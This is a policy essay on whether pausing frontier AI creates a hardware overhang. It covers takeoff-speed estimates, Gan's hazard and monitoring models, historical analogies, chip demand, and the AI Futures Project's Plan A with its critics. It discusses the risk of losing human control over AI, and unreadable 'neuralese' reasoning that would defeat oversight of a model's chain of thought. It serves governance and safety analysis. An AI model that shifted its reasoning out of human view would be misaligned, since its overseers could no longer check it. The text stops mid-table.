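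The two exponents measure slightly different things: Gan's gives the pace at one moment, for a company with a given model, while the AI Futures Project's describes how long a whole intelligence explosion takes. The two measures would be equivalent if compute stayed constant during the explosion. But Gan's takeoff lasts 18 months without a pause, and compute grows 8-fold over that period. A company that finishes sooner benefits from less of this growth. In his scenario, ten times the compute makes the company 3.2 times as fast at first but shortens the takeoff by a factor of only 2.3, from 18 months to 7.9. The AI Futures Project's factor is five, so the two estimates differ by more than the exponents suggest.

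Kwa's forecast, from METR, gives another set of values. In it, research output depends on compute and labour, each with its own exponent. His ranges imply a compute exponent between 0.52 and 0.88 if labour stays the same. A stock 4.84 times as large would then raise research output 2.3 to 4.0 times, and one 2.58 times as large would raise it 1.6 to 2.3 times. Kwa describes his inputs as educated guesses, and the AI Futures Project says that only some of the values in its model rest on data. All three sets of numbers come from people who follow each other's work, so their rough agreement is weak evidence.

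A constant exponent may also overstate what a very large stock can do. If compute grows fivefold while the number of researchers stays the same, they may run out of good experiments or fail to keep up with the results. The AI Futures Project allows for this by making compute and labour partly dependent on each other, so that even unlimited compute would not produce unlimited progress. Kwa prefers a constant exponent because it is simpler and he expects the ratio of compute to labour to change only 10- to 100-fold in the period he studies, too little to affect his results much. After a pause, AIs doing research on the new chips could make up for some of the shortage of human researchers.

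Each software improvement may also be harder to find than the last. Kwa's forecast includes this difficulty, so extra research output speeds up progress at first, but the effect gradually weakens unless automation or more compute offsets the growing difficulty. In Gan's scenario, better models make research steadily easier. How fast AI advances in the later months after a restart depends heavily on which effect is stronger.

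The number of chips might determine whether an intelligence explosion happens. In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, progress stalls until developers get more compute. Forethought argues that a large stock could therefore cause a fast intelligence explosion where a shortage of compute would have prevented one. If so, an exponent fitted to a gradual speed-up would understate the effect of the chips.

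### When faster catch-up lowers risk

A shorter takeoff sounds more dangerous, but Gan finds that it can reduce the risk of catastrophe, which he defines as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. In his scenario, the danger has two sources. Operating a dangerous model carries some risk every month, which he calls state hazard. Advancing to a more capable model, whose properties nobody yet knows, carries a risk of its own, called step hazard. He adds them up over the whole takeoff:

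total hazard = (state hazard per month × months at each level of capability, added over all levels) + (step hazard of every advance)

The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−total hazard), so the 75 percent in the AI Futures Project's example corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386. Gan assumes that each source contributes half of that total.

To isolate the effect of speed, he considers a pause in which safety research achieves nothing. A 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff keeps the world exposed to the first model for an extra year, which adds only 0.028 to the total hazard because that model is not very dangerous. After the restart, the company has more compute, so it spends less time at each of the later, more dangerous levels, which subtracts 0.201 from the total. The step hazard is unchanged because the company makes the same advances. The probability of catastrophe falls by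 4.7 percentage points, from 75 to about 70 percent.

If a pause begins later, the model that exists during it is more dangerous. In Gan's scenario, a pause adds as much hazard as it removes if it begins in month 12.8, when the company has covered about a third of the capability scale. Any later pause raises the risk, by 7.7 points if it begins in month 15. If the takeoff would take 36 months without a pause, a pause at the start lowers the risk by only 2.3 points, and a pause raises the risk if it begins after month 30.

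The exact month depends on the other assumed numbers, but not on the 75 percent. Gan notes that one group of forecasters put the risk of AI takeover at 25 percent by 2100, and that the median answers in surveys of AI researchers were 5 to 10 percent. If every hazard in his scenario were scaled down so that the risk came to 25 percent, the turning point would still be month 12.8, and a pause at the start would lower the risk by about 2.7 percentage points.

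The benefit occurs only if the danger of operating models rises steeply with capability. In this version of the scenario, the danger rises about 250-fold during the takeoff. If the danger were the same every month, any pause in which people learned nothing would raise the total risk, because the takeoff would still end later.

The benefit also depends on having more chips. If the factories stood idle and compute did not grow during the pause, the company would go through the later levels at its old pace, and the extra year with the first model would raise the risk by about 0.7 points. On this narrow question, continued production is safer than a halt. But a government that expected to learn nothing about safety would have little reason to pause.

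### When faster catch-up raises risk

Gan's result assumes that the danger of an advance depends on how far the company moves and not on how fast, so two small steps in a month are as dangerous as the same two steps in a year. This is hard to believe when progress is very fast. Developers who train a new model every week have less time to test each one, and outside assessors have less time to notice a problem. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies may need plans for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, and such plans are harder to carry out when the next run is about to start.

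Gan acknowledges that the overhang worry returns if faster advances are more dangerous. If doubling the speed also doubled the danger of each advance, his formula implies that the same 12-month pause at the start would add about 0.29 to the step hazard, more than it subtracts elsewhere, and the probability of catastrophe would rise from 75 to nearly 78 percent. The pause would make no difference if doubling the speed made each advance about 56 percent more dangerous. Nobody knows whether the actual increase in danger is above or below that.

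The AI Futures Project warns that unused compute could lead to a very fast takeoff when an international agreement ends. It expects such agreements to last longer than national rules, so more compute could build up.

Fast catch-up also adds risk when safety research does work. Gan estimates that a 12-month pause at the start, with the research compute moved to safety, would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent if the company then progressed at its original pace. A similar pause would leave a 20 percent chance if the company resumed with its full research share. The comparison is not exact because the second pause begins six weeks later, but a company that moves quickly through the later levels has less time to learn how to make its models safe.

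Using the extra chips for safety research gives the lowest risk. In one of Gan's policies, the company spends a year with all its compute on safety research, then follows its original development path with one eighth of its compute on capability research and the rest on safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 2 percent, or to 8 percent if safety research is only 0.69 times as productive as he assumes. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. Another version reduces that loss to 4.1 percent, with an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. In it, the company spends 7.5 months on safety and then divides its compute into 21 percent for capability research, 40 percent for safety and 39 percent for customers.

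These low figures depend on the company using the new chips as planned and on safety lessons from early models remaining useful for later ones. If half of that knowledge is lost as models improve, the first policy can keep monthly risk below Gan's limit only if safety research is slightly more productive than he assumes.

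## Whether a jump would follow: other technologies and lost demand

Gan's formula gives a faster restart only if developers come out of the pause with more chips and may use them freely. Critics of the overhang argument doubt that a real pause would leave developers in that position. The argument needs four premises:

1. AI hardware keeps improving or accumulating during the pause.
2. The pause ends fully, so developers can use all of the hardware at once.
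3. Developers still have the money and the skilled staff to use it.
4. Compute is the main limit on AI progress, so a lot more compute brings much faster progress.

Each premise can be partly true. If the stock of chips doubles during a pause instead of growing 4.84-fold, any jump would be smaller, but it may still happen.

### What happened to other technologies

In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for other technologies that had gone through an overhang, and concluded that there were no good examples. A good example needed a clear trend of improvement, then a pause with an outside cause such as a law or a war, then rapid growth back to the old trend. That growth had to come from an important input that had kept improving during the pause, as chips might for AI. He went through 21 case studies of technological progress and a database with 135 entries, several hundred graphs in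 all. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

The closest example was the land speed record. Record-breaking stopped in 1939 because the Second World War moved industry to more urgent work, and apart from a new record in 1947 there was little progress until 1963. Engines kept improving and military aircraft got jets, but private buyers could not easily get a jet engine until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record. Speeds then rose extremely fast for two years, but did not quite reach the old trend before progress paused again. Heninger notes that few people were spending money on the record, and that somebody might have fitted a jet engine earlier if the record had mattered more. AI companies would be unlikely to leave better hardware unused for years.

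Progress in optical cables slowed and then jumped, but for technical reasons rather than because of a ban. Most generations of cable needed one major design change, while the fourth needed three that worked together, so it came late and brought a large gain. Progress in particle accelerators, which were not banned either, also slowed whenever a design neared its limits and sped up when physicists found a new one.

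The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Manufacturing methods improved during Prohibition and foreign producers kept making alcohol, so American producers might have returned with much lower costs, but Heninger could not find usable cost data. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had become much cheaper. However, drinking also depends on habits, incomes and taxes.

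Heninger uses nuclear power to show that people do not expect overhangs in other technologies. American reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Advocates of looser rules hope construction costs will fall tenfold, back to their 1960s level. If the achievable cost had kept falling at the old rate despite the stricter rules, loosening them would make reactors about a million times cheaper, which nobody predicts. But Heninger based his trend on only four years of data, and he accepts that it would probably not have lasted even without the stricter rules.

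Heninger looked into the US Navy between the world wars. The Washington Naval Treaty restricted the building of warships, while aircraft and carrier operations kept improving. In one dataset, the navy's total tonnage rises almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945, and there appears to be an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. Heninger came to distrust the dataset because it mixes warships with support ships and seems to be wrong by a factor of ten in places. He concluded that the US Navy might have had something like an overhang, but with different causes. The United States was at war and would have built many ships with or without an earlier treaty. The case is therefore most relevant to an AI pause that collapses in an international crisis, when governments would spend whatever they could to get ahead.

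Very few of the several hundred graphs test the argument. A fair test needs a pause imposed from outside, an input that keeps improving during the pause, and a restart. Only land speed records, Prohibition and perhaps the navy come close. Land speed records show a partial catch-up, and the other two cases lack reliable data. This is too little historical evidence to predict a jump or to rule one out.

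Heninger also required a return to the old trend, but the safety concern doesn't depend on one. In Gan's scenario, a company never fully catches up but can still pass through the most dangerous levels of capability much faster than it would have without a pause.

### Lost orders for chips

Heninger's most important explanation for the missing examples is that a pause can remove demand for the input. Very fast cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines, so engine makers did not depend on them. But AI is one of the main markets for Nvidia's processors and the only market for Google's TPUs. Nvidia's dependence on AI has grown since he wrote, and data centres now bring in about 93 percent of its revenue.

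If a pause cut orders, Nvidia would have less reason to pay for new designs, and TSMC and the memory makers would build fewer factories. The stock of chips would then grow more slowly than before, and each new generation would improve less on the last. People who make this argument cite recent chip shortages as a sign that chipmakers invested too cautiously during a boom. If so, they would presumably be more cautious after losing some of their best customers. But the shortages may have happened simply because factories take years to build, however confident their owners are.

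How much demand would disappear depends on who buys the chips and what they use them for. The largest direct buyers are cloud providers, not AI labs. Cloud providers accounted for half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in mid-2025, according to Fortune (2025). TechCentral reported that four unnamed customers, which might include Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, made up 61 percent of Nvidia's revenue in a later quarter.

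Labs do rent many of these chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold that year while the world's stock tripled, so OpenAI took roughly 11 to 17 percent of the added compute. Its share of demand may be rising, since it has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, by Epoch AI's estimate.

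A pause on training would leave part of the labs' own demand in place. Epoch AI put Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for training and research compute and $2.7 billion for running its models for customers. A ban on all research would threaten about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending. A cap on only the largest training runs would threaten much less. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a small share of research compute spending at OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

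These figures allow a rough estimate of the lost orders. The five best-resourced developers had under two-fifths of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. If 60 percent of that went to research, a ban on their research would free about 23 percent of the world's accelerators. Owners could move these chips to services the pause still permitted, giving those services about 30 percent more compute. If those services had been growing by a factor of 2.2 a year, they would need the extra chips within four months. Orders might fall for those months and then recover.

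This assumes that demand for AI services keeps growing. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI found in 2026 that demand for tokens was outrunning supply. If that continues, the fall in orders could be even shorter. The large cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, according to *The Epoch Brief*. Some of that spending is based on the companies' expectation of better models, and a pause would make it harder to justify.

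Suppose that lower expectations slow the growth of the chip stock from 2.2 times a year to 1.5 times. After two years the stock would be 2.25 times its starting size instead of 4.84 times. Lost demand would remove two-thirds of the increase, but developers would still return to more than twice as many chips. To prevent any increase, orders would have to fall almost to zero.

That is plausible if governments also stop companies from running most of their chips. Some companies might stockpile for the restart, though waiting would usually be cheaper. Expectations about the restart matter more for chip designs and factories, because these take years to finish. Work that begins during a two-year pause would mostly earn money after it. A chipmaker has good reason to continue if it is sure of the end date, but not if it expects the pause to last ten years. A firm, believable end date therefore makes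 a large overhang more likely.

### How a pause ends, and who is still there

Heninger doubts that governments would lift a ban completely. Legislatures usually find it easier to pass a rule than to repeal one, and the coalition that won a temporary ban would still exist when the ban came up for renewal. The AI companies opposing it would probably have less money and influence by then. He cites a study of closely decided US state referendums, which found that about 40 percent of the policies were still in force a century later and that many of the others lasted decades.

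Restrictions can also outlast a ban. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences halted experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. After a conference at Asilomar in 1975, strict guidelines replaced the halt. Scientists have since relaxed some of them, but the rules are still stricter than before 1974. If an AI pause ended the same way, developers could use only as much of the new compute as the rules allowed.

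A pause could still end suddenly. *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 essay by Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts, lists several ways this might happen. The law might expire without renewal, a court might strike it down, or the government might repeal it because a foreign rival had made a surprising advance. Developers might also evade the rules. The accumulated hardware would not matter if the rules stayed in place and developers could not evade them.

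A growing stock of chips makes evading a pause more rewarding. Gan considers two rivals that both pause while their compute keeps growing. At the start, the one behind would need 12 months to catch up to where the other stopped; after two years of compliance, it would need only 5.7. A long pause with continued chip production could therefore become harder to keep, and if it collapsed, the chips would become available for AI development without any plan.

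AI might also lose investment and skilled workers during a pause. Heninger argues that investors respond to hype, and that even a temporary ban would persuade many that AI was no longer the next big thing. Investment could return quickly, but engineers who had changed careers would be harder to rehire, and fewer students would have entered the field. Two years is a short time for these losses to do much damage, particularly if AI companies keep serving customers and paying their staff. An open-ended pause, or one that removed most of the companies' revenue, would do more damage.

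### Whether compute is the main limit

One reader of Heninger's study replied on the AI Impacts blog that AI may differ from the technologies in the study. Progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, so a better input does not help much. For optical cables, for example, better factories could not have replaced the missing design. AI may be limited by compute instead, and compute will keep getting cheaper whether or not governments pause frontier development.

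Stein-Perlman asks how good a model would have been if somebody had trained it in 2018, five years early, with as much compute as GPT-4. If it would have been only slightly weaker than GPT-4, compute was the main limit during those years. If it would have been much weaker, developers were also short of good methods. He does not know the answer.

He compares two simple scenarios for what happens after a pause. In one, developers quickly return to where they would have been without it. In the other, they resume at their old pace and stay behind by the full length of the pause. The actual outcome would probably fall between the two. A company that pauses alone would lose its lead in the second scenario but might recover it in the first.

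The growth rates of software and hardware give a rough idea of where in between the outcome would fall. With METR's fivefold yearly growth in software efficiency and a stock of chips growing 2.2-fold a year, effective compute would normally grow 11-fold a year. The table uses the earlier example, in which software improves only 1.5-fold a year during the pause, and shows how long the resulting growth in effective compute would have taken at the normal rate.

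| Chip production during the pause | Effective compute at restart | Equivalent normal progress |
|---|---|---|
| Halts | 2.25 | 4 months |
| Stays flat | 5.8 | 9 months |
| Keeps growing | 10.9 | 12 months |

Even with growing chip production, developers at restart would have the means for only about one of the two years of progress. This estimate depends on METR's figure for software efficiency, which is very uncertain.

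A full catch-up is even less likely because developers would miss out on experience during a pause. AI Impacts points out that a training run of 10^28 operations would go better if the developer had done one a tenth as large a year earlier. Better models also bring in revenue, attract researchers, speed up research and produce useful data. A pause would interrupt all of this, although developers would keep the tools they already had.

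With one set of inputs, the AI Futures Model predicts an Automated Coder in 2030, but not until 2039 if compute for training and experiments stops growing at the start of 2027. This suggests that compute matters a great deal, but the delay follows from the model's assumptions about compute and so does not test them. The length of the delay also changes a lot depending on when growth stops.

### Two years of progress at once

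A jump is a reason not to pause only if rapid progress is worse than the same amount of progress spread out. Stein-Perlman asks how much better two years of steady progress would be than two years of no progress followed by a jump to the same point.

Whether AI progresses smoothly for two years or stays still and then jumps, the world ends up with equally capable AI. But with the jump, the world uses older models for those two years, and they are presumably less dangerous. Suppose the danger from AI in use rises steadily from 1 unit a month to 3 over two years of smooth progress. The average is 2 units a month, so the total is 24 × 2 = 48 units. If AI stays at its first level for two years and then jumps, the total is 24, so the jump is safer by this measure.

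The step hazard, the danger of making the advances, may depend on their speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that it does not if each risky experiment carries its own fixed danger. One way to write the other possibilities is:

danger of a given amount of progress ∝ speed^(p − 1)

Here the danger per month is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power p. If developers make two years of progress in six months, they move four times as fast as normal. Compared with making the same progress at normal speed, the total danger is the same if p is 1, twice as large if p is 1.5 and half as large if p is 0.5. Nobody has measured p for AI.

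The two economists conclude that faster technological progress usually lowers long-run risk, because the world spends less time at each dangerous level. This holds only if all relevant technologies speed up together. In one of their examples, safety tools and policies improve at a fixed rate, and speeding up only the dangerous technology makes long-term survival impossible. Safety measures that improve this way are a reason to delay, since they would have improved for two years by the time of the jump.

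Other safety measures depend on studying the more capable models. Stein-Perlman thinks time is most valuable to safety researchers near the end, when models are powerful and the dangers are clearer. Companies, auditors and governments may also respond better if they see capabilities arrive gradually. The best reason to prefer smooth progress is that a jump would take away much of this learning.

Defenders of a pause can reply that a real jump would not be instant. Safety researchers lose time with advanced models only if developers use up the overhang faster than they would have crossed the same levels without a pause. In the earlier example with growing production, the takeoff shrinks from 18 months to between 8 and 10, so researchers lose 8 to 10 months with newer models. Whether a pause is worthwhile then depends on how much they can learn in two years with older models, compared with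 what they would have learned in the lost months.

### Which pauses make the premises true

| Premise | Pause limits only training | Pause limits all use | Pause also stops production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware improves or accumulates | Mostly true, because services still need chips | True if somebody pays for chips that cannot run | True for designs, but not for the number of chips |
| The pause ends fully | Depends on the law | Depends on the law | Depends on the law, and new chips come months later |
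| Money and skills are ready | Mostly true | Doubtful, because AI companies lose most of their income | Doubtful, and chipmakers may lose staff too |
| Compute is the main limit | Partly true | Partly true | Probably true, because chips are scarce |

A pause that limits only training comes closest to meeting the assumptions of the overhang argument. AI companies keep their customers and most of their staff, chipmakers keep selling, and researchers can still improve software on a small scale. This kind of pause also costs the industry the least, so it may be the easiest for governments to agree on.

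If governments limit nearly all use, as in Buterin's soft pause, much of the apparent jump comes from switching old machines back on. AI companies might need months to raise money and rehire staff, so they might not use all the hardware at once even if allowed to.

A pause that also stops chip production leaves the least room for a jump. Better designs and software would still be available at restart, but the stock of chips would be about a fifth of what it would have been without a pause. Compute would then probably be the main limit on AI progress until factories had delivered more chips.

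## Building more chips during a pause: Plan A and its critics

One of the most detailed plans for slowing AI would have factories build more chips than ever. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, recommends rather than predicts a deal called Plan A, in which the United States and China slow AI development together while their stocks of chips keep growing. In its scenario, superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) arrives in 2040 with the deal and in 2030 without it. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project's researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

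Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote Plan A, defended it in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He and his co-authors put the chance that something like it happens at 5 to 20 percent. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15 percent chance that it ends in total catastrophe.

### What happens to the chips

Under Plan A, the two governments reach their agreement in 2029. They take joint control of the supply of new accelerators, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides can inspect.

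Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes controlling the supply of new chips as the easy part, because so few companies design or manufacture AI chips. The governments would tell Nvidia, Huawei, TSMC, SMIC and other chip companies to ship only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries would check that they complied. Most existing chips are in data centres too large for inspectors to miss, and sales records would lead them to many of the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that these methods would account for 98.5 percent of existing chips. Kokotajlo expects the first monitoring equipment to cost less than $10 billion and to add 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre.

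In the early 2030s, companies keep training better models, but only up to a ceiling that both countries raise together. Around 2035 they stop at AI that matches the best human experts. The pause lasts until about 2040, or longer if necessary, while huge numbers of these AIs work on making superintelligence safe.

Compute grows throughout Plan A. Forethought quotes the plan's figures, which have compute growing about fivefold a year (0.7 orders of magnitude) from 2030 to 2033, nearly double the 2.6-fold growth of 2026. From 2034 to 2040, it grows by a factor of 1.3 to 2.0 a year (0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude). Growth slows partly because of a cap-and-trade system, in which governments limit how much new compute anyone may build and companies trade the permits. The aim is to stop any economy from more than doubling in a year.

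### Why build more

Chips are easier to control than algorithms. Kokotajlo estimates that large data centres hold about 99 percent of the compute useful for AI progress, so inspectors can monitor almost all of it at a limited number of sites. An algorithm spreads as soon as enough people understand it and cannot be uninvented, whereas governments can undo a build-up of chips by destroying them.

More compute would also let developers use safer but less efficient methods. Today's models do much of their reasoning in written steps, known as a chain of thought, which people can read and check. Future models may reason in "neuralese", strings of internal numbers that people cannot read, because it is more efficient. Suppose that keeping the reasoning readable takes ten times as much compute. Kokotajlo argues that developers with a growing stock of compute could accept this "safety tax", since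 they would have ten times the compute in a year or two. With a fixed stock, the tax would slow them down tenfold.

His estimate fits the early years of Plan A, when a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. At the rates planned for 2034 onwards, the same increase would take three to ten years. Developers would therefore have to run the safety methods that need the most compute largely on the chips they had accumulated before the pause.

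Kokotajlo also thinks that most of the danger comes from new kinds of AI, and that making a familiar kind larger or running more copies of it adds only a little risk. If AI has to progress, he would rather the progress came from more chips than from new designs that might break existing safety techniques.

Astral Codex Ten argues for allowing some progress because agreements between rivals do not last. The START treaties on nuclear weapons held for a few decades before they were suspended in 2023, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Plan A is therefore meant to finish its work within a decade or two by using large numbers of AI systems to do research, and these need chips to run on.

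Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted at length in Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, expects people who work with AIs on safety to settle on wrong answers. He prefers a full shutdown, though he thinks Plan A might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to order one. If he is right about the safety work, the extra compute would do little to improve safety and would still have to be dealt with when the agreement ends.

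### Dry tinder

The AI Futures Project and its critics call the accumulated compute "dry tinder". The chips are harmless while the agreement keeps them out of research on more powerful AI, but they would fuel an intelligence explosion if the agreement broke down. The term describes a hardware overhang made up mostly of chips already running permitted work.

Tom Davidson works out the size of the problem in his Forethought essay. Three years of growth at 0.7 orders of magnitude multiply compute by about 100 by the start of 2033. One more year at that rate and six at 0.2 multiply it by about 100 again by 2040. Each tenfold increase again counts as a fivefold speed-up:

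- If the deal breaks down in 2033, the explosion is 5 × 5 = 25 times faster and takes about two weeks instead of a year.
- If the deal breaks down in 2040, it is 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 times faster, which Davidson rounds to 600. A year shrinks to less than a day.

The result is very sensitive to the factor of five. A list of open research questions that the AI Futures Project published the day after *Plan A* gives a best guess of six, with an 80 percent chance that the true value is between 3.5 and 8. The table also includes the value implied by Gan's exponent of 0.5.

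| Speed-up from ten times the compute | Deal breaks down in 2033 | Deal breaks down in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 (Gan's exponent) | 10 times | 100 times |
| 3.5 (low end) | 12 times | 150 times |
| 5 (Davidson) | 25 times | 625 times |
| 6 (best guess) | 36 times | 1,296 times |
| 8 (high end) | 64 times | 4,096 times |

The figures for 2040 are much less reliable than those for 2033, because they come from applying the same factor four times in a row, far beyond anything observed. Some steps in research also take time however many chips are available, because researchers need the result of one experiment to design the next. Kokotajlo's example in the interview is milder than Davidson's. Developers who were a year from superintelligence in 2029 might be a month from it in 2033, which would still leave a government very little time to respond.

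Building more chips during a pause also increases the number of companies and countries that could start an intelligence explosion. Only a few have enough compute today, but many more would during the 2030s, and each would have to worry that another might start one first. Davidson thinks this makes the pause itself less stable, since a country that fears a rival's secret project has a reason to start its own.

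How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. If someone thinks extinction is 99 percent likely anyway, a faster explosion adds little risk. The added risk is much larger if the danger would otherwise be only 10 percent because compute was too scarce for an explosion.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A would make the new chips easy to destroy. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal began, which would return both to roughly the compute they had before. The project calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

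Kokotajlo describes two ways to do it and would use both. In the first, new American chips would regularly need a code from China to keep running, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. This resembles the weekly signatures in Buterin's soft pause, except that the rival country would issue the code instead of three international bodies. In the second, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If relations collapsed, each country could seize the other's sites, and the staff would presumably wreck the chips before handing them over. Kokotajlo hopes this would cause less bloodshed than a missile attack on a data centre outside Washington, which could start a world war.

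Davidson doubts that either side could detect a violation in time. If an intelligence explosion takes two weeks, three days of uncertainty use up about a fifth of it, and if it takes only a day, the response comes too late. Kokotajlo relies on openness to catch violations quickly. Plan A would publish in real time what research data centres are doing, so that rival companies, foreign governments and independent scientists could all raise the alarm. This should be much faster than monthly inspections, but the public still has to recognise dangerous research.

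Destroying the chips could also take too long, because the country that broke the deal might be ready to defend its data centres. Davidson suggests banning its armed forces from the area around them. The arrangement gets harder with more than two powers. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would have to be within reach of the United States and some within reach of China. Neither country could stop Europe on its own, so each would have to trust its main rival to do its part.

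His greatest doubt is whether a government would go through with it. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that launches missiles expects missiles in return. With compute, fear of retaliation would instead protect the violator, because a country that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own. It would give up a large part of its economy, immediately and for certain, to prevent a disaster that might not happen.

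China would have another reason to hesitate. In Plan A, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute in 2040, China 20 percent and other countries 45 percent. Each also keeps some chips in "cold storage", safe from destruction. The United States has 80 percent of these, China 8 percent and other countries 12 percent, matching their shares of compute before the deal. Carrying out the threat would therefore cut China's compute from more than half of America's to a tenth.

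A violator that kept its factories could soon replace the chips lost with its data centres, so Plan A also puts new fabs and robots in special zones where the other side can destroy them. By the late 2030s these zones would contain most of the physical economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against mere export controls on its chips, and he expects the pressure against destroying whole industries to be far greater. One possible fix he mentions is to let highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. But governments would then have to trust AI with an act of war while researchers were still studying whether AI can be trusted.

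Kokotajlo accepts that the cost would be huge and considers this useful, because governments would be tempted to use a cheap threat in trade disputes. In his view, a government would destroy the chips if it was frightened enough and would use ordinary diplomacy for everything else. He concedes that the threat might fail. In his example, a new American president favours faster AI, and some companies claim they can now build superintelligence safely. Other countries are worried but not certain, so they do nothing. Kokotajlo thinks this would still be better than today's race, because the world would have had several more years to study the problem.

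That defence is weakest late in the plan. The economy depends more on the chips every year, so carrying out the threat would do more economic damage as the hardware overhang grows.

The countries that would host the data centres or make the chips might also object. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than sovereign states. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control parts of the supply chain and would bargain for exemptions, security guarantees and a share of the profits. One sceptic quoted by Zvi cannot imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, but Zvi does not think this part of the plan is especially hard if the money is good. Kokotajlo would look for another host if Canada refused. He expects some countries to welcome the role because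 it would give them power over machines that everyone else needs.

### Freezing hardware first

Davidson's alternative is to ban the production of new compute and the construction of fabs, and let AI advance slowly through better software. Little hardware overhang would build up. If the agreement collapsed, developers would have to order chips and wait for them, whereas under Plan A they would already have them.

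Suppose the deal breaks down in 2033, when developers would need another year to reach superintelligence with 2030's stock of chips. With 100 times the compute, they would need about two weeks. Under a freeze, they would be equally close only if software research had already done 96 percent of that year's work. This comparison favors Plan A because it leaves out the fact that Plan A also allows some progress before 2033.

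Forethought's case for starting with a freeze, which it does not claim is certainly safer, is that governments will learn more later, for example whether they can detect violations quickly and whether the threat to destroy data centres is believable. If they start with a freeze, they can still build more compute if they need it, whereas if they start by building and the safeguards do not work, they have to destroy chips and factories on which people's incomes depend.

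Changing course after a freeze would be slower than this suggests, because even well-maintained idle fabs need months to deliver new accelerators. Governments that wanted to keep that option would have to pay for the idle fabs and their staff. They would also have to decide whether the construction ban covered fabs that make chips for phones and cars, since those fabs could later make AI chips.

Davidson accepts that a freeze has serious drawbacks of its own:

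- Developers with a fixed stock of chips would be more likely to turn to efficient but unreadable methods such as neuralese. He replies that people will have to learn to make such systems safe eventually, and could do so with help from less capable AIs.
- Better software would probably leak to secret projects, while new chips would not. He suggests tighter security and a preference for algorithms that work well only on very large numbers of chips, or only on the particular hardware in the permitted data centres.

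Kokotajlo adds that the economy would grow less without new data centres, and that governments could not undo the software progress if AIs began to improve themselves dangerously.

Even so, the two sides' positions are close. Kokotajlo calls the freeze "a very reasonable alternative plan" and would be happy with it. The AI Futures Project wants someone to develop a version of Plan A that holds AI back mainly by limiting compute, which it says would be easier to enforce. In the comments on the project's announcement, a contributor to the scenario argued for one such version, Plan A*, in which governments heavily restrict the supply of compute and let algorithms advance. The contributor thought this could often gain 15 to 30 years by itself. One of Plan A's authors replied that it was among about five plans that could compete with the published one.

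### Gan's clock

Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree partly about how long an agreement can last while chips accumulate. Gan tries to calculate this in *Agreements Have a Clock*. He considers two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind, that both stop capability research but continue safety research while compute doubles every six months. He then asks how much time the leader would have to react if the follower secretly resumed capability research.

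In each month of a secret programme, the follower closes the gap in capability in two ways:

follower's progress = own research + 0.106 × remaining gap

The last term represents what the follower learns from the leader's existing work. It accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress at first but shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to make up a six-month lead.

The follower's own research depends on compute. With a research elasticity of 0.5, the speed at which it could do research doubles every year that compute keeps growing, even if it obeys the agreement and doesn't use the chips for research. A secret programme that begins in month 24 therefore has four times the research capacity of one that begins on the first day, and it catches up in 5.74 months, although the gap between the two countries looks the same as before.

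The sooner a cheating country could catch up, the better monitoring needs to be to expose it in time. If monitoring would expose the country an average of m times a month, and the country needs w months to catch up, the chance of exposing it in time is 1 − e^(−mw).

Whether a country cheats depends on what it stands to gain. Gan assigns each country a value of 1 for survival and 4 for full control over the future. The two countries split the 4 equally unless one wins outright. The risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Gan then subtracts 0.8 for developing or 0.2 for pausing. Cooperation is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country. By the same method, an open race is worth 1.0, a successful secret advance 3.2, and pausing while the rival wins 0.6.

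These numbers set a lower and an upper limit on monitoring:

monitoring needed to deter cheating = ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ÷ w = 0.383 ÷ w

most that a country will pay for = 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.056

Here 2.2 is how much better a successful secret advance is than a race, 1.5 is how much better cooperation is than a race, and 27 is the assumed cost of one unit of monitoring. The limits meet when w is 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level in month 18.9, and from then on the countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

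| Month of the pause | Catch-up time in months | Monitoring needed | Value of cooperation after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
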